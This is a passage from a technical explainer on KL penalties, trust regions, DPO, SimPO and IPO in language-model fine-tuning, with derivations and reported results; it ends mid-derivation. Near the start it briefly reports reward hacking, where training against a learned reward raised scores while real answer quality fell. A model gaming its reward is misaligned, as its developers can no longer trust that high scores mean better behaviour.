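That is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that a trust region is essential even at very low learning rates. Their simplest unlimited method also used importance weights without clipping, and it collapsed. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but an obvious possible explanation is that their sampler and trainer computed different probabilities for the same tokens. They deliberately trained in 16-bit precision to expose numerical instability. If so, many of the collapses without clipping are caused by mismatches between the sampling and training software, and clipping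 happens to limit their effects.

Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, also attributes the instability to the mismatch, and mainly to drift, a persistent bias between the two programs that accumulates with every step. He derives a term that cancels the drift when added to the update. On models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters with low-precision sampling, this correction alone matched or beat methods that use importance weights. Ryabinin considers eliminating the mismatch impractical because it would slow sampling. Shen and colleagues' 8.7% figure suggests that the slowdown is now modest for at least some models, though Ryabinin's objection may still hold for heavily compressed samplers.

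### The old policy moves every round

Stable training can still take a model far from where it began, because the clipping interval resets with each batch. Suppose clipping were a hard limit, so that no token's probability could grow by more than a factor of 1.2 per batch. A token that starts with probability 0.01 and always has a positive advantage could still reach $0.01 \times 1.2^n$ after $n$ batches. It would pass 0.5 after 22 batches, or after 16 with DAPO's limit of 1.28. With a hard lower limit of 0.8, a token's probability could fall from 0.99 to below 0.01 in 21 batches.

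The one-update Countdown runs lasted 800 rounds, so 22 rounds is a small part of a run. Most tokens won't move like this, because their advantages change sign from batch to batch and the movements partly cancel. Steady movement happens where the same thing consistently gets a higher reward, and the arithmetic is the same whether that thing is a sound method of proof or a phrase that a reward model scores too highly.

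A better step limit doesn't change this, and it can get the model there sooner. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a learned reward model. The reward after 150 steps was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO, and after 450 steps it was 70.3 and 45.2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the DPPO version from step 150 won 80.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, up from 59.4% before training. Later versions had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, even though DPPO was still limiting the movement in each round. Qi and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking.

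By contrast, if a token's probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.5, a KL penalty to the reference model would be the same whether the rise took one round or 22.

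## What does the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem give, and what goes with it?

With a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model. Several methods, including direct preference optimisation, rely on this formula, and most of them stop working when β, the penalty's coefficient, is zero. But at the small values of β common in recent recipes, the formula constrains a model only weakly, because the penalised objective is only slightly lower for a policy that differs from the best one.

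### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The derivation follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

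$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Writing the denominator as $Z\pi^*(y)$ and taking $\log Z$ out of the sum gives

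$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, its score is $\beta \log Z$, and any other policy $\pi$ scores $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ lower.

The KL-penalised problem has only one optimal policy, $\pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this from the objective being strictly concave, and adds that $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability as long as the reference model does.

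Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely response is wrong and earns a reward of 0, and the other two are correct and earn 1. With β = 0.5, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for the wrong response and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for the correct ones. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.7, 1.478 and 0.739, which add up to 2.917. Dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities, which are about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25.

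| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Exact solution | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Correct responses only, 2 to 1 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Second response only | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Third response only | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

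The exact solution still gives the wrong response about a quarter of the time, because at this β, reducing that further would add more KL penalty than reward. The probabilities of the two correct responses keep the 2 to 1 ratio they had under the reference model, since both are multiplied by the same factor.

### The solution as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

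The likelihood can be a probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing the solution, because dividing by $Z$ cancels the extra factor. The wrong response then has a likelihood of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and the correct ones have a likelihood of 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.095, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25 again. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

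The KL-penalised objective is then an evidence lower bound, which statisticians maximise when they can't compute a posterior exactly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the problem one of approximating a sensible distribution. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking.

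Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without minimising a divergence makes models degenerate, while a method that minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. The argument is persuasive for dialogue or fiction, where a model that always produced its single best text would be useless. It is weaker for a mathematics problem with one right answer, although they point out that a full distribution still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian reading doesn't determine how large β should be.

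### How far the reward can move the policy

For rewards of 0 or 1, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's chance of success on a prompt. The total weight on correct responses becomes $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{1/\beta}$, while the weight on wrong ones stays at $1 - p_{\text{ref}}$. $Z$ cancels when one is divided by the other, so

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}$$

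In the example, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, a success rate of 76%. The multiplier grows extremely fast as β falls.

| β | Factor by which the odds of success rise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 10⁴³⁴ |

There is also a general limit on how far the best policy can be from the reference model. The formula implies that

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

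If every reward is between 0 and 1, then $r/\beta$ and $\log Z$ are both between 0 and $1/\beta$, so their difference, the log-ratio, cannot exceed $1/\beta$ in size. With β = 0.5, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of 7.4. With β = 0.001, the limit on the log-ratio is 1,000, which allows almost any change. If the reference model gives the tokens of a 1,000-token response a typical probability of 0.7, the log-probability of the whole response is about −357. A policy that produced this response every time would have a log-ratio of about 357 for it, well within the limit.

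The exact solution raises probabilities less than this bound suggests. With 0/1 rewards, $Z$ is at least $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{1/\beta}$, so a correct response's probability can grow by a factor of at most $1/p_{\text{ref}}$, however small β is. As β shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33 in the example.

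A small β does little to hold the policy at $\pi^*$, because any other policy scores lower on the objective by only β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. At β = 0.001, a policy that always gives the second response falls short of the 2 to 1 mixture by $0.001 \times \log 1.5$, or about 0.0004. One extra success in a thousand samples changes the average reward by more than that.

### What decides the outcome without a penalty

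At β = 0, the last three policies in the worked example all score 1, as does every other mixture of the two correct responses. Which one training reaches therefore depends on the optimiser's path.

A short calculation shows how much the path matters. Give each response its own adjustable logit. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of response $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

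where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Both correct responses have the same advantage, but the likelier one gets a push twice as large, so its lead grows. If the optimiser starts at the reference model and follows this gradient in very small steps, then by the time the wrong response is down to 1% the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.925 and 0.065. A proportion of 2 to 1 has become 14 to 1. A natural-gradient method, which changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone, would have kept the proportion at 2 to 1. The two methods start from the same model and maximise the same objective, yet they arrive at different policies.

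Random sampling adds to the effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a GRPO simulation with three equally correct tokens. Even when the tokens started with equal probabilities, one gained a lead by chance, and training amplified that lead until the token dominated. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. For responses with exactly equal rewards, the natural-gradient case suggests that the objective merely permits the collapse, while the update rule and sampling noise cause it.

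Once a correct response has become rare, it is hard to recover. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that the response's chance of appearing in a group of samples and its expected gradient both shrink in proportion to its probability. A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. With a KL penalty, recovering the response improves the objective, but the difficulty remains if the training code estimates the penalty from the policy's own samples, because a response that never appears contributes nothing to the estimate.

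Even without a penalty, however, training on the policy's own samples tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. The example shows this tendency only partly. The ordinary gradient reached a divergence of 1.35, while the smallest that allows 99% success is 1.14 and always giving the second response would mean 1.61. Clipping can change the path training takes, but the tied policies still score equally.

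### Reading the reward from the probabilities

Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

In the example, β times the log-ratio is −0.535 for the wrong response and 0.465 for each correct one. Adding $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.535, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 1. $Z$ is impossible to compute for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

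Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models on human preferences without a reward model. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Replacing each reward by its expression in terms of the policy cancels $Z$. Choosing the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable then means minimising

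$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs only a fixed set of compared responses and the probabilities that two models assign to them, with no sampling during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the derivation doesn't depend on model size.

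DPO relies on both β and the reference model. If β is zero, the expression inside σ is zero for every policy, so the loss is always log 2 and the policy can't learn from it. Deleting only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves a usable loss, but it is the loss DPO would give if the reference model assigned the same probability to both responses in each pair. SimPO removes the reference model in this way and makes other changes. IPO keeps the reference model but replaces the logistic loss.

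The same rearrangement also turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem. For any two responses to a prompt, the difference in reward should equal the difference in β times the log-ratio, so the optimiser can minimise the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} - \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

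If the pairs cover all responses, only $\pi^*$ brings this loss to zero. The equation holds for every response, whichever model generated it, so the loss can use stale samples without correcting them by a probability ratio.

At β = 0, the policy drops out of this loss too. The method works with the old policy in place of the reference model, but it then solves a different problem. Each exact round multiplies the current policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $n$ rounds give the solution for a penalty of $\beta/n$ towards the starting model. This effective penalty shrinks as training goes on, as it also does when a recipe repeatedly resets its reference.

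### Changing β after training

Developers usually choose β by training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that one trained model can stand in for the others. Dividing β by a number λ raises the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power λ, and that factor is proportional to the ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Therefore

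$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left[\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

Applying λ = 2 to the worked example gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32, the same as the solution for β = 0.25.

This is exact for whole responses, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead apply it one token at a time, which is an approximation. They run both models and take a weighted sum of their logits, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference model. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

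In their experiments, the mixtures behaved much like models retrained with the corresponding β. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its text started to become incoherent. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

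Anyone can mix the logits of two models, even if one was trained without a penalty, but λ then loses its meaning. A model trained at β = 0 isn't the solution for any penalty strength, so the formula no longer predicts what the mixture corresponds to.

### Learning from fewer samples

The penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a learner estimates rewards from noisy feedback and computes the best policy for its estimates. If the estimates are off by about $\delta$, the policy's log-probabilities are off by about $\delta/\beta$. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of such errors, and the shortfall is $\beta$ times the divergence, so the shortfall is roughly $\delta^2/\beta$. With $n$ samples, $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes the shortfall about $1/(\beta n)$. Without a penalty, the learner can pick a response that is worse than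 the best one by about $\delta$, so its shortfall is about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this intuition into theorems. They studied a setting in which the learner sees a prompt, gives a response and receives a noisy reward. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best penalised score, for $\epsilon$ below 1/256 and β below 1/4, any algorithm needs in the worst case a number of rounds of at least the order of

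$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\,\epsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $N$ measures how many different reward functions the learner has to tell apart. They also gave a two-stage sampling method that needs on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\right) \log N$$

rounds. The coefficient $D$ is small when the reference model's own responses are varied enough to reveal errors in the estimated reward everywhere. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, followed this with an algorithm that explores by acting on optimistic estimates, so as to avoid strong assumptions of that kind. Its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

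How much this helps depends on β. For an accuracy of ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and $\log N$, the sample counts are 1,000 with β = 0.1 and 10,000 without a penalty. With β = 0.001, $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ is 100,000, so the penalty doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. The faster rate applies only when ε is smaller than β.

The theorems also measure success by the penalised score. A developer who wants the highest unpenalised reward has to count the reward lost to the penalty, which can be of the order of β for graded rewards. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the top reward may then require a β of about $\epsilon$, which makes the two rates the same. So the penalty speeds up learning partly by setting an easier target, and that is only a benefit if staying near the reference model is valuable in itself.

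### How closely training follows the formula

The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, but a language model can represent only some distributions. Korbak and colleagues note that the exact posterior may not be one of them. Training also runs for a limited number of steps and uses gradients estimated from samples.

GRPO changes the solution in a further way, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the consequences for rewards of 0 and 1. If the old policy succeeds with probability $p$, the advantages are

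$$\hat A = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ for a correct response}, \qquad \hat A = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ for a wrong one}$$

The gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where the raw rewards have a gap of 1. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the odds of success after solving one round exactly are

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}$$

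The square root is never more than one half, so GRPO's penalty is at most half as strong as it would be with the same β and raw rewards. It is weaker still on prompts that the old policy nearly always or nearly never solves. In the worked example, the first exact round raises the success rate from 30% to 97%, and the second raises it above 99.99%, whereas with raw rewards it would stay at 76%. The probabilities of the two correct responses stay in a 2 to 1 ratio throughout, because both responses have the same advantage. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the square root, so the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses stays at 1.

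This process doesn't always settle at a fixed success rate, but Mroueh proved that when it does, the rate is higher than the reference model's. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum. To test it, Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The gap between each question's success rate and its predicted value narrowed and then levelled off. Mroueh attributes the levelling off to computational and statistical error. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the test questions, because the model wasn't trained on them, so the results resemble the theory's predictions more than they confirm them.

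### When the best policy lacks variety

Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the second. Their argument uses the ratio between two responses in the exact solution:

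$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A small β magnifies even a slight difference in reward. With β = 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's is about 10⁴³ times what it was under the reference model. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the solution keeps the reference model's preference at every β. For example, if the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another, so does the solution.

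This result is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof guarantees that every response has a probability above zero. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition but is too small to give varied answers in practice.

Changing the direction of the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual direction as a way to preserve variety. With the reference model on the left, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is

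$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example this gives 0.29, 0.47 and 0.24. The correct responses are still at 2 to 1, because equal rewards still mean equal factors.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2 in the correct format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all runs but one collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model was already more likely to write before training. The formula only partly explains this, because it predicts that the two numbers keep their original proportion. It doesn't explain why one disappeared, let alone why some runs settled on 2. Those results look more like the path-dependent collapse that happens without a penalty, which is plausible if the penalty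 was too weak to keep the policy near its optimum.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the exact solution is varied. It takes the correct response $z$ that is most likely under the reference model and gives every other correct response a bonus of $\beta\,(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. In the worked example, the third response's reward rises from 1 to about 1.35, and the solution's probabilities become roughly 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40. In the test with two numbers, many runs with MARA produced both about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that hadn't been used in training, and did better on most measures of variety. The bonus is proportional to β, so this remedy also disappears when β is zero.

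## Do SimPO and IPO show that the reference model is unnecessary?

Neither method shows that the reference model is unnecessary. Both build on DPO and learn from fixed pairs of responses. SimPO removes the reference model, and its results show that a short round of training on such pairs can work without one. IPO keeps the reference model, and its loss is meant to restore the KL penalty's effect, because the penalty in DPO can stop restraining the policy.

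### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by the policy's average log-probability per token. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, the loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y)}{|y|}$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. The four main runs used β of 2 or 2.5 and margins between 0.3 and 1.6. DPO's loss has a similar form once the reference terms stand apart:

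$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma_{\text{ref}}\big)\big], \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

So DPO sums log-probabilities where SimPO averages them, and its margin varies from pair to pair with the reference model's own preference.

Suppose the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 60.

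| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −100 | −45 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −95 | −48 |
| Policy's average per token | −0.95 | −0.80 |

With β = 0.1, DPO's margin for this pair is −5.5. The policy's own gap is 0.1 × (−95 + 48), or −4.7. Subtracting the margin gives 0.8 inside σ, so the gradient has fallen to 31% of its maximum. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's expression is 2 × (−0.95 + 0.80) − 1, or −1.3, and its gradient is at 79% of its maximum. DPO's gradient has shrunk because the policy has improved on the reference model, even though the policy still gives the loser's tokens higher probabilities on average.

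Meng and colleagues wanted to remove this discrepancy because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

### What deleting the reference leaves

Deleting the reference from DPO's loss amounts to using a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability. With $N$ possible responses, the divergence from a uniform reference is

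$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log N - H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Penalising this divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, and the best policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ with no reference model in front. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that preference learning without a reference is equivalent to this entropy-rewarded problem. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, built on that result to derive SimPO much as Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

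A penalty for moving away from a uniform reference does nothing to keep a model fluent, because almost all of that reference's probability lies on random strings of the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 times as many possible responses of 101 tokens as of 100.

The derivation also covers only the loss without length averaging or a margin. Çağatan and Akgün treat these as practical additions, but with either one the loss no longer corresponds to a KL-penalised problem. In DPO, raising any response's log-probability by 1 raises its implied reward by β. In SimPO the reward rises by $\beta/|y|$, which with β = 2 is 0.02 for the winner above and 0.033 for the loser. No fixed reference model can produce that difference, because a reference only adds a constant to each response's score. If every response had 200 tokens, SimPO at β = 2 would match DPO with a uniform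 reference, a coefficient of 0.01 and an extra margin. When lengths vary there is no single coefficient, so the exact solution and the formula for changing β after training don't apply.

The margin γ also means that SimPO's loss no longer describes a consistent set of preferences. With γ = 1, two responses with equal scores would each beat the other with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27. These probabilities add up to 0.54, when they should add up to 1.

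### The original results

Meng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In the "Base" set-ups, they first fine-tuned a pretrained model on public conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of compared responses. In the "Instruct" set-ups, they started from models that Mistral and Meta had already tuned. Those models generated five new responses to each prompt, and a small scoring model picked the best and the worst for training. AlpacaEval 2 used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models' responses to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

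| Set-up | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 44.7% |

SimPO also beat DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points in all four set-ups on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. It cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, although developers can avoid DPO's extra memory use by computing the reference model's probabilities separately.

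These were strong results for models of this size in 2024, but it isn't clear that removing the reference model explains them. When Meng and colleagues kept the margin but summed log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the score fell to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, both well below DPO, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. A longer response has a lower total log-probability because it has more tokens. DPO's reference model offsets much of that effect, so a method without one needs another way to correct for length.

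The SimPO paper also tests the reverse, adding length averaging to DPO while keeping its reference model. On Mistral-Base this raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, so averaging accounts for nearly the whole gain there. On Mistral-Instruct it lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%, so averaging doesn't explain SimPO's 32.1%. Better data also narrowed the gap between the methods. After a stronger reward model relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs, SimPO still led on length-adjusted win rate, by 53.7% to 48.2%, but the two methods tied at 47.5% without the adjustment.

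SimPO's best model was trained from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 67.8% using DPO. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, it ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original Gemma model. That was the highest rank for a model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024.

### How far SimPO models drift

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's divergence from the starting model was "reasonably small" even though nothing in the loss penalises it. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. But they measured the divergence on winning responses from a held-out set, so they could have missed a change in the text the model itself generates. They also warn that without a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

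The mathematics scores show more damage than the divergence suggests. These are accuracies on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Set-up | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 50.7% |

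SimPO lost accuracy everywhere, but DPO lost almost as much on average and IPO had the worst result. Including a reference model in the loss did not protect accuracy at these settings.

The learning rate mattered more. After users complained about the released Llama 3 model, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates and tested it without worked examples on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

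| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the GSM8K score by about 20 points, but the Gemma 2 model's score barely dropped at any learning rate tested.

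A low learning rate can replace a limit on how far the model moves in total because the training is short. UltraFeedback's standard paired version has about 64,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 500 updates, and the model can only move as far as 500 small steps allow. Reinforcement learning that runs for thousands of updates can move the model further.

CPO and ORPO also have no reference model, but they add a different restraint, a supervised term that raises the probability of the winning response. CPO combines this term with DPO's loss with the reference deleted, while ORPO combines it with a comparison of the two responses' odds, calculated from average token probabilities. In training on the relabelled Llama 3 data, adding the supervised term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

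### DPO when one response always wins

IPO comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, who showed that DPO's penalty can lose its grip. Let $h$ be how much further the policy favours the winner than the reference model does:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

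DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$. If people always prefer $y_w$, nothing offsets this term, and it keeps falling as $h$ grows because its slope, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, shrinks but never reaches zero. The best $h$ is therefore infinite for every positive β, so the loser's probability goes to zero.

The same conclusion follows from the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, in which a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses, a policy that always gives the first one has a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, from the reference model. No finite β makes the penalty on that divergence outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

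People rarely agree unanimously on which of two responses is better, but preference datasets often make it look as if they do. A typical dataset records only one judgment per pair, so the chosen response appears to be preferred 100% of the time. Even with three raters per pair, if 80% of people prefer one response, all three raters will agree about half the time.

Azar and colleagues argue that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this because a separately trained reward model never fits the data perfectly and gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can outweigh. DPO skips the reward model and loses that accidental protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the removed reward model as an important source of regularisation.

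### Deriving IPO's squared loss

IPO replaces the unbounded reward with a bounded one, the probability $g(y)$ that people prefer response $y$ to one drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$ that produced the data. The objective is the average of $g$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so $\tau$ has the same role as β. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as the usual penalised problem with a different reward.

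As in any penalised problem of this kind, the exact solution makes $h$ equal to the difference in reward divided by the coefficient:

$$h(y, y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}$$

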